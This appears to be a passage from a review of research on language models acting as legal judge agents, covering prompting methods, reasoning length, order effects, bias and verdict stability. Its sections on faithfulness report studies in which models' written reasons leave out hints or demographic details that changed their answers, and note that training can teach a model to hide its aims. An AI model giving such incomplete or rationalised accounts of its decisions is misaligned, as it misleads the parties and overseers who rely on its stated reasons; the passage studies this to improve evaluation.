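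Jiang and Yang (2023), in *Legal Syllogism Prompting*, used an older scheme, the legal syllogism, in which the law is the major premise, the facts are the minor premise and the judgment is the conclusion. They explained this to a version of GPT-3 in one sentence, told it to reason that way and asked it to name the charge in 800 Chinese criminal cases, 100 for each of eight common charges. The model was right in 68.5% of cases when it used the syllogism, compared with 64.5% when it answered directly and 58.75% when it reasoned step by step.

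The open instruction to reason step by step could lead the model to a wrong verdict. In one case, a defendant kicked a victim to the ground and took a phone by coercion. Reasoning step by step, the model listed the kick and the taking separately and concluded that the crimes were theft and assault. With the syllogism, it stated the law on robbery first and recognised both acts as parts of one robbery. In another case, a thief had surrendered to the police, and the model, reasoning step by step, convicted him of "theft and surrender".

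The syllogism prompt got 32 more of the 800 cases right than asking for a direct answer, but accuracy on intentional injury fell from 94% to 91%. Jiang and Yang also selected charges that the model already handled fairly well. Across the full test set, the model identified the right charge only about 30% of the time without added instructions. With an earlier version of GPT-3, the step-by-step prompt scored 49% and the syllogism 40%, although that model's output was too unstable for a firm comparison.

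The model had to recall the law from memory, and only some of its mistakes led to a wrong charge. In one negligent injury case, it wrote that negligently causing serious injury constitutes intentional injury, and then returned the wrong charge. In a robbery case, it cited Article 266 of the criminal code instead of Article 263 but still reached the right charge. An early error affects the verdict only if later steps depend on it. A judge agent that has the legal code in its prompt should misstate the law less often, though it can still misread it.

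### Expert steps and the models' own steps

*Benchmarking Multi-Step Legal Reasoning* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 1,389 Chinese decisions about insider trading, or trading shares on information the company has not made public. Legal experts, with help from a language model, recorded about 43 details of each decision, such as when the information arose, how the trader learned of it and the size of the fine.

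The researchers compared three prompts. The standard prompt gave the model the role of a legal expert, described the case and asked for a complete chain of reasoning with conclusions, but prescribed no steps. The second added six steps that experts had drawn from real cases: how the inside information arose, when the trader became aware of it, the trades, the illegal gains, the applicable law and the penalty. The third required the model to devise its own steps and then follow them strictly.

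The benchmark has two scores, recall and a grade. Recall is the average share of the experts' recorded details that the model's answer matches. For the grade, a DeepSeek model rates each answer A, B or C, worth 100, 50 or 0 points. Neither score measures whether the verdict was right. The table compares the standard prompt with the expert steps for nine of the models.

| Model | Recall, standard | Recall, expert steps | Grade, standard | Grade, expert steps |
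|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B-Chinese | 46.8 | 53.9 | 29.6 | 60.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 53.5 | 58.9 | 58.1 | 79.7 |
| GPT-4o | 66.1 | 71.8 | 68.5 | 89.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 61.3 | 58.1 | 68.5 | 57.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 65.7 | 62.3 | 80.0 | 68.1 |
| o1-mini | 72.5 | 70.1 | 69.7 | 55.5 |
| o3-mini | 63.6 | 67.4 | 82.9 | 84.5 |
| QwQ-32B | 65.7 | 55.5 | 93.7 | 59.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 65.8 | 58.6 | 94.8 | 62.7 |

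The expert steps raised the grades of 11 models and lowered those of 8. They mostly helped models that had done poorly without them. Six of the seven models with the highest grades under the standard prompt got worse. With the standard prompt, o1-mini had the highest recall in the comparison, 72.5%.

The last four models in the table are reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. Yu and colleagues suggest that the expert steps kept these models from reasoning in their own way, which led them to misapply the law and invent parts of the analysis. That could explain why QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 got worse, but it can't fully explain the results. Qwen2.5-72B and DeepSeek-V3 also got worse, though they are not reasoning models, and o3-mini, which is a reasoning model, improved slightly.

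In one case, an office manager at a company group in Shenzhen had bought 83,700 shares a week before a deal became public in December 2007. With the standard prompt, DeepSeek-R1 applied the securities law of the time and received an A. With the expert steps, it cited the 2019 version of the law and received a C. It also started to calculate the illegal gains, as instructed, although the file contained no share prices. Although the steps made the reasoning worse, both answers found the manager guilty of insider trading and recommended confiscating the profits and imposing a fine of one to five times that amount. The benchmark does not show how often the steps changed a verdict.

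Both scores have weaknesses. Recall counts details such as the trader's sex and year of birth, so a sound analysis loses marks for omitting them. The grading model saw all three answers together, in a fixed order and labelled by prompt, which may have affected its grades. However, its instructions listed almost the same six stages as the expert steps, which should have favoured the answers that followed those steps, so the large falls for QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 are hard to dismiss. Human experts also agreed with about 88% of the grades in a sample of 380.

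Yu and colleagues report that the models' own steps consistently improved the answers and did better than the expert steps. They show this comparison in a chart but not in their table of scores. If the result holds for judge agents, researchers should ask for steps without dictating them. But in a simulated society, researchers could then no longer compare the same step across hundreds of rulings.

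### Do longer chains of reasoning help?

Zhang, Grabmair and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter*, studied how models compare a case with a precedent. A program generated 253 problems for each of three tasks, using the kinds of facts that matter in American trade secret law. Every case is a list of four facts, each favouring the plaintiff or the defendant. Formal rules determine the right answer, so the experiment needed no grader.

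In a simplified example, a company sues a former employee for taking its secrets. The company had no security measures, which favours the employee, but the employee knew the information was confidential, which favours the company. In the precedent, another company without security measures lost. In Task 1, the model must list the differences that weaken the comparison, and here the only one is the employee's knowledge.

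In Task 2, the model must decide whether a given difference is significant. A difference is significant if it supports a legal point that nothing in the other case supports, and if nothing in the other case can substitute for it on any point. The company in the precedent had no evidence that the defendant knew of any confidentiality, so the employee's knowledge is significant. In Task 3, the model must find all the significant differences itself, and a single omission or false addition makes the answer wrong.

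Every model scored 100% on Task 1. The table shows the results for the other two tasks, including the average number of reasoning tokens for right and wrong answers.

| Model | Task 2 accuracy | Tokens, right / wrong | Task 3 accuracy | Tokens, right / wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.1% | 3,081 / 4,456 | 23.3% | 6,126 / 7,355 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.8% | 2,977 / 2,951 | 21.7% | 7,371 / 6,896 |
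| Qwen3-235B, thinking | 78.7% | 9,246 / 10,872 | 34.0% | 15,393 / 16,134 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 77.1% | 1,568 / 1,865 | 22.5% | 3,607 / 4,077 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64.8% | 5,088 / 5,250 | 11.5% | 15,263 / 15,290 |
| Qwen3-235B, non-thinking | 30.0% | none | 0% | none |

Models usually used more computation on wrong answers than on right ones. On Task 2, GPT-5 wrote 45% more when it was wrong. Zhang, Grabmair and colleagues call the pattern consistent, but Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote slightly less before its wrong answers in both tasks, and for Gemini 2.5 Flash the difference on Task 3 was negligible. A difficult problem can make a model both write more and fail more often, so the pattern doesn't show that long reasoning causes errors. To separate the effect of length from that of difficulty, researchers would have to give a model the same problems with different limits on its reasoning.

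Comparing the two Qwen models gives better evidence on whether reasoning helps at all. Both received the same written procedure in the prompt, but only the thinking version worked through it at length, and it was far more accurate. The two versions differ in their training, so the longer reasoning may not explain the whole gap. But listing the steps in the prompt was evidently not enough for the non-thinking version to match that accuracy.

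These tasks resemble logic puzzles, which may explain why reasoning helped so much here. Yu and colleagues cite an analysis by Sprague and colleagues, who found that chain of thought mainly improves performance on mathematical and symbolic tasks and sometimes worsens it on others. If so, writing out steps should help a judge agent more when it calculates unpaid wages than when it weighs whether a landlord acted reasonably.

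GPT-5's accuracy fell further on Task 3 than an accumulation of small errors would suggest. Each pair of cases contains at most eight facts. If GPT-5 assessed every difference with the 92% accuracy it had on Task 2, and its errors were independent, it would get all eight right about 52% of the time, but it did so only 23% of the time. Either the problems in Task 3 were harder, or the model failed to carry its intermediate results forward. For Qwen3's thinking version, accumulated errors could account for the whole drop.

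In one record of its reasoning, gpt-oss-120b reasoned correctly from a false premise. It wrote that the plaintiff in the precedent had no support on a certain issue, although the defendant's use of invasive techniques provided that support, and therefore concluded that a difference between the cases was significant. Qwen3 worked through the same problem with many repetitions and applied the rules more accurately.

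### A provisional judgment halfway through the evidence

A judge agent in a staged trial may form a view before it has heard the whole case. In *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026) tested whether stating this early view changes the final one. They gave GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 simplified versions of six real Polish criminal cases. Each had an introduction with the charges, a part that suggested guilt and a part that suggested innocence. The models rated the probability of guilt from 1 (definitely innocent) to 10 (definitely guilty).

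The researchers varied whether the incriminating or the exonerating part came last, and whether the model gave a rating only at the end or also after the first part. They ran 720 trials per model with each version of the instructions. For comparison, they used an earlier experiment by Wojciechowski and colleagues, in which Polish judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers and laypeople rated the same cases. The table shows the average final ratings.

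| Last part of the evidence | Ratings given | GPT-4o | GPT-5.2 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exonerating | final only | 3.54 | 4.79 | 4.54 |
| Exonerating | halfway and final | 4.24 | 4.75 | 4.00 |
| Incriminating | final only | 4.77 | 5.02 | 5.38 |
| Incriminating | halfway and final | 6.04 | 5.35 | 5.77 |

The models and the people all gave higher ratings when the incriminating evidence came last. Under probability theory, this is an error, because the same two pieces of evidence should lead to the same belief in either order. When they gave a single rating, the order made a difference of 1.23 points for GPT-4o, 0.84 for the people and 0.23 for GPT-5.2.

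The halfway rating increased the effect of order in all three groups, to 1.80 points for GPT-4o, 1.77 for people and 0.60 for GPT-5.2. People moved further towards whichever evidence they had read last. GPT-4o became more inclined to find guilt in both orders, which Bessis and colleagues call a measurement bias. GPT-5.2 rated guilt higher only when the incriminating evidence came last. With the incriminating evidence last, the halfway rating raised GPT-4o's average from 4.77 to 6.04, across the midpoint of the scale. If a court convicted above the midpoint, asking for a halfway rating could decide some cases without any new evidence.

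Bessis and colleagues suggest that the model may anchor on its earlier answer, meaning that its final rating ends up closer to its halfway rating than it otherwise would. This could explain the higher ratings when the incriminating part came first, since the halfway rating was presumably high, but it does not explain the result for the other order. The model presumably gave a low rating after reading only the exonerating part, so anchoring should have lowered the final rating. Instead, GPT-4o's final rating rose by 1.27 points. Perhaps the model gave the second part too much weight because it treated it as new information that called for a revision.

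The extra rating interrupts the file with a question, and this interruption, rather than the partial conclusion, may change how the model processes the rest. Bessis and colleagues propose a control in which the model answers a neutral question at the halfway point. If the final ratings still shifted, the interruption would be responsible.

The researchers also tried three changes to the instructions: telling the model to act as an impartial legal expert, to reason carefully and take its time, or to reason carefully, take its time and be ready to justify its rating from the case description. Asking GPT-4o to reason carefully reduced the effect of order by 0.32 points, about a fifth. None of the changes reduced GPT-4o's measurement bias. With GPT-5.2, telling the model to be ready to justify its rating roughly doubled the effect of order, increasing it by 0.39 points. That instruction and the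 legal expert role also increased the effect of the halfway rating.

These attempts do not test written reasoning, because the model had to return only a number and could not write a justification even when told to prepare one. Bessis and colleagues deliberately left out chain of thought because extra reasoning steps would have interfered with the effect of the halfway rating. A model that had to list the evidence on both sides before giving its final rating might be less sensitive to order.

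Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.2 left the pattern almost unchanged, so random sampling does not explain it. But with only six cases tested, the size of the effect could be different in others. The results apply more to some judge agents than to others. The judge in the company town reads the whole file before it writes anything, so it never commits to a view after seeing only part of the evidence. SimCourt's judge writes a summary after each stage of the trial, and a summary that leans towards guilt might have the same effect as a halfway rating.

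### Removing the explanation

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* tests the effect of written reasons more directly, in models used as graders. In its main experiment, 13 models explained their assessment of two answers before choosing the better one. The researchers then repeated the experiment but told the models to give only their choice. Each model compared every pair twice, with the answers in opposite orders, and the researchers counted how often the two choices disagreed.

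On easy pairs, where the answers came from models of very different ability, removing the explanation made 10 of the 13 graders less consistent. Llama 3.1 8B contradicted itself on 36% of pairs, up from 22%. On hard pairs, where both answers came from the same model, 7 graders became less consistent and 6 became more consistent. Qwen3-30B's contradiction rate rose from 41% to 65%, and DeepSeek-V3's fell from 47% to 35%.

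The researchers conclude that weaker models need the explanation on hard pairs, while some of the strongest can do without it. Their figures only partly support this. Without explanations, GPT-4o-mini, one of the weaker models, became more consistent, and GPT-5-Chat became slightly less consistent. Another possibility is that a grader comparing two nearly equal answers has to find a difference to write about, and finds a different one each time.

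A further experiment supports this explanation. Contradictions fell by about 16% when the model first wrote a list of criteria for each question and then applied it to every pair of answers. The researchers infer that graders otherwise change their criteria from one pair to the next. In a lawsuit, the legal code already supplies fixed criteria, so a judge agent may gain less from writing its own. Counting contradictions can also miss poor grading, because a grader that called every pair a tie would never contradict itself.

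### Reasoning and demographic bias

Written steps could reduce demographic bias by directing the model to the legally relevant facts, or increase it if the model mentions a defendant's ethnicity in its summary and then bases an argument on it. No known experiment has settled this by comparing the same legal decisions with and without written reasoning. The JudiFair experiments don't allow this comparison because the models wrote no reasoning.

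Evidence from outside the law is mixed. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) compared graders with and without a thinking mode. Thinking made their choices more stable against every kind of bias tested, including cues about gender, race and health. Excluding the bias toward long answers, average consistency rose from 83–91% to 91–94%. This suggests reasoning can help a model disregard an irrelevant cue, at least when it only has to choose the better of two answers.

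*Does Reasoning Introduce Bias?* (2025) concludes that chain of thought can spread social stereotypes in answers to open-ended questions about social groups, even though it can improve performance in maths and coding. The experiments used a language model to detect the bias, with no human check, and tested smaller versions of DeepSeek-R1 because the full model was too expensive to run. *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?* (2025) found only a weak link between bias in five models' reasoning and bias in their answers. A judge agent's verdict may therefore be prejudiced even if a researcher finds no prejudice in its written steps.

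JudiFair would be a good place to test this in law. Researchers could give a model the same pairs of case files, such as one with a male defendant and one with a female defendant, and ask for the sentence with no reasoning, free reasoning, or IRAC steps before it. If the gap between the two defendants' sentences shrank when the model wrote steps, the steps would have reduced the bias. They would also need to check the average sentence, because the gap would shrink too if the model became equally harsh to both defendants.

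## Whether the written reasons cause the verdict

Courts give reasons so that the losing party can see why it lost and appeal if the grounds are bad. This only works if the stated grounds decided the case. A judge agent may write a careful opinion that cites the right article, while its verdict depends on something in the file that the opinion never mentions.

### Faithful, plausible and correct reasons

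Faithfulness is the degree to which written reasons reflect what produced the verdict. Reasons can be plausible, meaning they convince a reader, and legally correct, meaning they state the law accurately and apply it properly to the facts, without being faithful. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026) warns that an unfaithful legal explanation can look principled while concealing a biased or arbitrary pattern. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), which tests GPT-5.4 on European human rights cases, considers reasoning good if it rests on the facts and applies the articles at issue. A model could meet that standard with reasons that played no part in its decision.

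Suppose a landlord keeps a deposit and submits an undated photograph of a stained carpet. When the file describes the tenant as a nurse, the judge agent writes that the photograph cannot show when the stain appeared, so the landlord has not proved damage. When the file describes the same tenant as unemployed, the agent writes that the photograph shows the stain and nothing suggests an earlier cause, so the landlord wins. Each opinion is defensible on its own, so a reader who saw only one would not notice that the tenant's job, which neither opinion mentions, decided the case.

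In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) set out what faithful reasons require. Each step must make a difference to the conclusion, the conclusion must depend on the steps, and the reasons must include every critical factor. The reasons need not describe every computation inside the model. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) distinguishes the error of leaving out a factor that influenced the answer from the error of naming one that did not. The judge in the carpet case makes the first error. It would make the second if it cited an article that had no effect on its verdict.

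### Cutting the reasoning short or adding an error

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) had a model reason through multiple-choice questions, usually in three to six sentences. They then cut the reasoning off after each sentence, or removed it entirely, and asked for an answer without further reasoning. If the answer was the same wherever they cut, the model had reached it early. The reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions, but more than 60% of the time on algebra problems.

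In a second test, the researchers replaced one sentence in the model's reasoning with a mistaken version and let the model continue from there. One problem stated that 30% of a population own a television and that 24% of those owners have at least four. When the researchers changed the 24% to 20% in the reasoning, the model calculated 6% instead of 7.2% and chose a wrong option.

If editing a model's written reasons changes its answer, that is evidence that the model used the edited text, but not that the reasons are complete. A judge agent could rely on its written summary of the evidence and also on the tenant's job, without mentioning the job. Barez and colleagues add that an edited passage may be unlike anything the model would write, so the answer may change because the text is strange rather than because the step mattered.

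An unchanged answer is also ambiguous, because a model may have several routes to the same answer and still reach it when one step is removed. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) removed one sentence at a time from the reasoning of 16 leading models on sentiment and maths tasks. In general-purpose models such as GPT-5.4, fewer than 18% of the sentences proved necessary. The study calls such reasoning decorative, but overlapping steps could also explain the low percentage.

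Settling on a verdict before writing the reasons does no harm if the verdict is right. A strong model can probably determine that 29.5 is below a minimum wage of 30 before it writes anything, and the calculation it writes still gives the parties a correct reason for the verdict. Lanham and colleagues found that larger models' reasoning was less faithful on most tasks, perhaps because these models needed it less.

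In *RFEval*, Han, Lee and Do (2026) inserted a whole flawed argument instead of one wrong sentence. They tested 12 open models on 7,186 problems, including 1,082 multiple-choice law questions. A model passed if the flawed argument changed its reasoning or its answer, and if the model either kept the two consistent or openly justified any change of position. The pass rate was 70% in law, the highest of seven tasks, compared with 28% in maths and 24% in coding. Han and colleagues suggest that legal questions allow several defensible lines of argument, so a model can take up a new one without contradicting itself.

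Part of the high legal score may reflect how readily models adopt a bad legal argument, which would be a weakness in a judge agent. Under this definition of faithfulness, a model that spotted the flaw in an argument, explained it and returned to its original answer would fail, because the argument had not changed its answer. Accuracy also predicted faithfulness poorly, so the model with the most correct verdicts may not give the most faithful reasons.

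### Adding a hidden cue

Another test is to add a cue that should not affect the answer and check whether the model mentions it. Turpin and colleagues did this in 2023 by giving models sample questions whose right answer was always in the same position. According to Barez and colleagues, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that position on new questions, which lowered accuracy by as much as 36%. The models' explanations never mentioned the pattern and argued for the wrong answers in detail.

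In 2025, Anthropic researchers tested two reasoning models with six kinds of hint. When a hint influenced the answer, it appeared in the written reasoning 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% of the time for DeepSeek-R1. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, extended the test to 12 open models. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and again with each kind of hint, which always pointed to a wrong answer. Young counted a case as influenced if the model switched to the hinted answer, and Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint. It did in 69.7% of influenced cases overall, and rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The table shows the results for five kinds of hint.

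| Hint | Influenced cases | Model acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata gives this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 3,232 | 79.4% |

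The first row is the most relevant to a staged trial, because a judge agent that states a provisional view halfway through the evidence might later be influenced by that view and leave that influence out of its written reasons.

The percentages depend heavily on the method. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% here and 39% in Anthropic's study. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a possibly updated model and a broader definition of acknowledgment. Classifying the same responses a second way raised the overall figure from 69.7% to 82.6%.

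*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint influenced the model's answer. In 55.4% of them, the model mentioned the hint in its preliminary thinking but not in its visible answer, and in another 11.8% it mentioned the hint in neither. Parties who received only the final opinion could therefore miss most such influences. Young found a similar gap, but the prompt asked the model only to select an answer, so the visible text may have left out most of its other reasons too. A model told to write a full opinion might disclose more.

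A model's written reasons are incomplete if they leave out a cue that changed its answer. Mentioning the cue shows only that the model reported that one influence. The test also works less well on newer models because, according to *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026), such cues rarely change their answers.

Reasoning in fixed steps may make a judge agent less likely to invent reasons for its verdict. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) attached false labels to summaries and found that models grading the summaries often made up explanations to fit the labels, but did so less when they reasoned in structured steps. This is only weak support for requiring such steps of a judge agent, because the study covers one grading task and reports no confidence intervals.

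### Changing a detail about a party

In a lawsuit, the hidden influence is more likely to be a fact about a party than a professor's opinion. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, looked for such influences in seven models' decisions on hiring, loans and university admissions. Their test has four steps:

1. A language model proposes characteristics that might matter, such as religion.
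2. It writes two versions of each application that differ in that characteristic.
3. The researchers count the pairs with different decisions and test whether these favour one version more often than chance would.
4. Another model checks how often the written reasons in those pairs cite the characteristic. If they do so in no more than 30% of cases, the researchers report a hidden bias.

Claude Sonnet 4 reached opposite decisions on two loan applications that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. It treated the same debt-to-income ratio as decisive in the rejection and as outweighed by good credit in the approval. Over 2,500 applications, it approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed.

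A positive result shows that the characteristic shifts decisions on average and that the reasons usually omit it. The model answered each version only once, so its decision on this particular loan may have changed by chance rather than because of religion.

In an example from Mayne and colleagues, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue into four men and steering it into four women. It let the car continue, citing the general principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it steered into the men. If a court gave that reason in the first case, people would expect it to let the car continue in the second case too.

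Even so, Mayne and colleagues argue that explanations are useful for predicting what a model will do. They had other models predict its decision on a similar case, with and without its explanation of the first decision, and measured the gain:

Gain = (a₁ − a₀) / (1 − a₀)

Here a₀ is the predictors' accuracy without the explanation, and a₁ is their accuracy with it. For example, an improvement from 80% to 86% gives a gain of 0.3. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, the gain ranged from 0.11 to 0.37, although 5% to 15% of explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer.

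The gain is weaker evidence of faithfulness than it seems. When the researchers replaced a model's explanation with one that an unrelated model had written for the same answer, about nine-tenths of the gain remained. Most of the benefit may therefore come from having any sensible explanation. The tenth that disappeared is better evidence that a model's explanation contains information about its own decision that another model's explanation lacks.

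### Tests on legal decisions

Experiments on legal decisions have mostly changed the law or the facts. In *Cited but Not Consulted*, Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026) changed the law. They asked seven open models whether the facts of European human rights cases violated Article 8 (private and family life), and then whether the same facts violated Article 3 (torture and inhuman treatment). The models changed their verdict in 31% to 59% of cases, with 30 cases per model.

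An unchanged verdict may be correct, because the same facts may violate neither article. In a similar test on confidentiality agreements, the researchers changed the obligation in question, and the right answer changed in 12 cases per model. A model that followed the contract would have changed its verdict in all 12, but the models did so in only 50% to 67% of them. In the other cases, the models may have misread the contract. Some of the changes also came from wording alone, because rephrasing the question altered 14% to 23% of the human rights verdicts.

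Sadhu and colleagues also replaced the name of an American precedent with "Doe v. Roe" and left the surrounding text unchanged. This changed the model's choice of legal holding in at most 22% of cases. They acknowledge that the text may already have contained everything the model needed. They conclude that naming an authority is weak evidence that the verdict depends on it. Their results support that conclusion but don't show how often a model's stated legal reasons differ from what caused its verdict.

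For *JPO* (2026), lawyers changed one decisive fact, such as the quantity of drugs, in each of 500 criminal cases. *JPO* reports that its training method made a model substantially more responsive to such facts, and presents this as evidence that the written reasons cause the verdict. But the test shows only that the verdict depends on the facts, so a model that wrote no reasons could also pass it.

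*FACET* (2026) comes closer to testing the reasons themselves. According to Sadhu and colleagues, the experiment changed facts in American tort cases, which concern compensation for harm, and checked whether the model then named different factors as important. The model did so for moderately standard factors but not for the most standard ones, so a model may keep citing textbook factors regardless of the facts.

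No published experiment seems to have changed an irrelevant detail about a party to a lawsuit and compared the resulting opinions. Researchers could ask models for written reasons on JudiFair's pairs of criminal cases and apply the four-step test from the loan experiment.

### Human judges also rationalise

Human judges also omit what influences them, as the federal judges did when their verdicts in the war crimes appeal varied with a sympathy they never mentioned. Barez and colleagues give three reasons for holding models to a higher standard:

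- Other people can check a person's account against documents and other direct evidence, while users often rely on a model's reasoning without any such check.
- Training can teach a model, deliberately or by accident, to hide its aims, and people normally receive no such training.
- Researchers may inspect a model's internal activity, but law and morality restrict such inspection of human minds.

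The first reason applies better to witnesses than to judges, who usually deliberate in private. The third depends on future progress, because Barez and colleagues concede that the most detailed inspection methods often scale poorly. A more practical difference is that researchers can rerun a judge agent's case with one detail changed.

Written reasons can also constrain a decision even if they don't record how the judge reached it. A judge who leans towards the landlord but finds no article of law to support that result must change the verdict or publish a poorly supported opinion. An appeal court can review the stated grounds without knowing the judge's motives. Reasons can constrain a judge agent's verdict in this way only if the agent writes them before the verdict.

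Arcuschin and colleagues offer some indirect evidence that written reasoning reduces bias. They found hidden biases of 3 to 5 percentage points in hiring, while an earlier study of the same résumés found 6 to 12. They note that the difference fits the earlier study's finding of the same effect, though their stricter methods may also have contributed.

Having to give reasons constrains a judge less where the law leaves room for choice. Both opinions about the stained carpet are defensible, so a judge required to write one could still have decided the case based on the tenant's job.

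### When a judge agent needs faithful reasons

A researcher who studies how a minimum wage affects a simulated society needs correct verdicts and sums. The legal code determines both, so the researcher can check them without knowing how the judge reached them. In small disputes under mechanical rules, a human reviewer can likewise redo the calculation. Legally correct reasons make that review faster even if they did not cause the verdict.

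Researchers can use an opinion to explain the judge's behaviour only if the written reasons caused the verdict. A judge may cite precedent often even if precedent does not guide its verdicts. Its opinion also does not reliably show which part of the case context misled it. It is safer to test a suspected influence by changing or removing it and seeing whether the verdict changes.

The parties need faithful reasons most when the law allows a range of outcomes, as in criminal sentencing, because they can't compare the verdict with a single correct answer. A defendant can appeal a stated ground but has no way to challenge an influence that the opinion leaves out. A court using a judge agent would have to run the same case file many times, with and without a suspected detail, to find such influences.

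## Whether the same case gets the same verdict twice

A court that reruns a case to look for a hidden influence needs to know how often the verdict changes when the file stays the same. If a judge agent changes its verdict on an identical file a third of the time, then a single reversal after the tenant is described as unemployed instead of as a nurse is weak evidence of bias. Verdicts on the same case can vary because of random sampling, the way providers run the model, and harmless changes to the prompt.

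### Where the variation comes from

Developers deliberately have models pick each token by random sampling. The model scores each possible next token and divides the scores by the temperature T before converting them to probabilities, which raises the odds between any two tokens to the power 1/T. Suppose "guilty" and "not guilty" are the only options and "guilty" is four times as likely at T = 1, so the judge returns it in 80% of runs. At T = 0.5, "guilty" is 16 times as likely and comes up in about 94% of runs. At T = 2, it is twice as likely and comes up in about 67%.

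A judge agent that writes reasons first also samples every word of those reasons, and an early choice can change the verdict. Grimmelman, Sobel and Stein show this in *Generative Misinterpretation* with an American insurance case about whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping". Federal judge Kevin Newsom had asked ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping" and then whether it covered the trampoline, and the answer was yes. When the three researchers put the same questions to GPT-3.5, the answer was no. If the model happened to end its list of examples in the definition with "other features", a seemingly minor choice of words, it was three times as likely to include the trampoline as to exclude it.

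Even at a temperature of 0, identical prompts sometimes produce different verdicts. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, and Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, list several suspected causes, which they could not test because the models run on the providers' servers. One is rounding, which can make a sum depend on the order of the additions. If a computer that keeps four digits adds 0.4 to 1,000 and then adds another 0.4, it gets 1,000, because each sum rounds down. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 1,001. Providers process many users' requests together, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions. Some models also send each token through only a few of their component networks, and other users' requests can affect which ones. These differences are tiny and matter only when two possible next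 tokens are almost equally likely, but the rest of the text then continues from a different word.

Changes to the prompt are a separate problem. Two wordings of a question are different inputs, so even a model with no randomness may answer them differently, and rerunning one wording will not reveal this.

### Agreement between runs and majority votes

If a judge agent returns "guilty" with probability p, two independent runs agree when both return "guilty" or both return "not guilty":

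Agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

If a judge returns "guilty" in 80% of runs on the same case, the probability that two independent runs agree is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. They therefore disagree 32% of the time.

An obvious remedy is to run the case several times and take the majority verdict. With five runs, "guilty" wins if it comes up five, four or three times:

Majority = p⁵ + 5p⁴(1 − p) + 10p³(1 − p)²

At p = 0.8, this is 0.3277 + 0.4096 + 0.2048, or about 94%. The table shows how much voting helps at other values.

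| "Guilty" in one run | Two single runs agree | Majority of five is "guilty" |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 52% | 68% |
| 80% | 68% | 94% |
| 95% | 91% | 99.9% |

Voting makes the judge's most common verdict more frequent, whether or not that verdict is right. If the judge convicts in 80% of runs but the law requires an acquittal, a single run is right 20% of the time, a majority vote of five runs is right 6% of the time, and a majority vote of eleven is right about 1% of the time.

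Models can give the same wrong answer every time. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) had models label passages in contracts, with 30 labels to assign and 12 responses for each. Gemini 3.5 Flash gave the same answer all 12 times for 25 of the labels, but 4 of those 25 answers were wrong. Voting over the 12 responses would not correct these errors.

Taking a majority vote over repeated runs can increase bias. Suppose a judge agent rules for the tenant in 60% of runs when she is a nurse and in 40% when she is unemployed. If a majority of five runs decides the verdict, the rates become 68% and 32%, so the gap grows from 20 percentage points to about 37. If the rates were 90% and 80%, voting would narrow the gap from 10 points to 5, because the tenant usually wins whether or not she has a job. An irrelevant detail biases the majority verdict most when it changes which verdict is more common.

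A split in the votes can show that a verdict is uncertain. At p = 0.8, five runs are unanimous only about a third of the time, so a researcher who recorded every vote would usually see some disagreement. Readers can't see that disagreement if only the majority verdict is published.

### Repeated grading at temperature 0

The largest measurements of variation between identical runs come from models used as graders, so they are indirect evidence about judge agents. Ayyagari had four models compare the answers of ten AI assistants with a fixed reference answer. Each grader repeated every comparison ten times at a temperature of 0, with the model version unchanged. The table shows how often two runs disagreed on two standard sets of questions, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.

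| Grader | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | not completed |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.94% | 5.29% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 9.71% |

These averages combine many stable comparisons with a few very unstable ones. On Arena-Hard, Gemini gave the same verdict all ten times in 87.5% of comparisons. In the other 12.5%, any two runs disagreed about 40% of the time on average. The true disagreement rates may be higher, because Ayyagari did not stop the provider from reusing stored answers.

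Most of this noise disappeared when Ayyagari added up the results. Gemini's five highest-ranked assistants were the same in all ten runs. A researcher measuring how often a judge agent convicts across hundreds of cases can therefore tolerate some variation in single verdicts, but a stable average doesn't help a defendant, who gets only one verdict.

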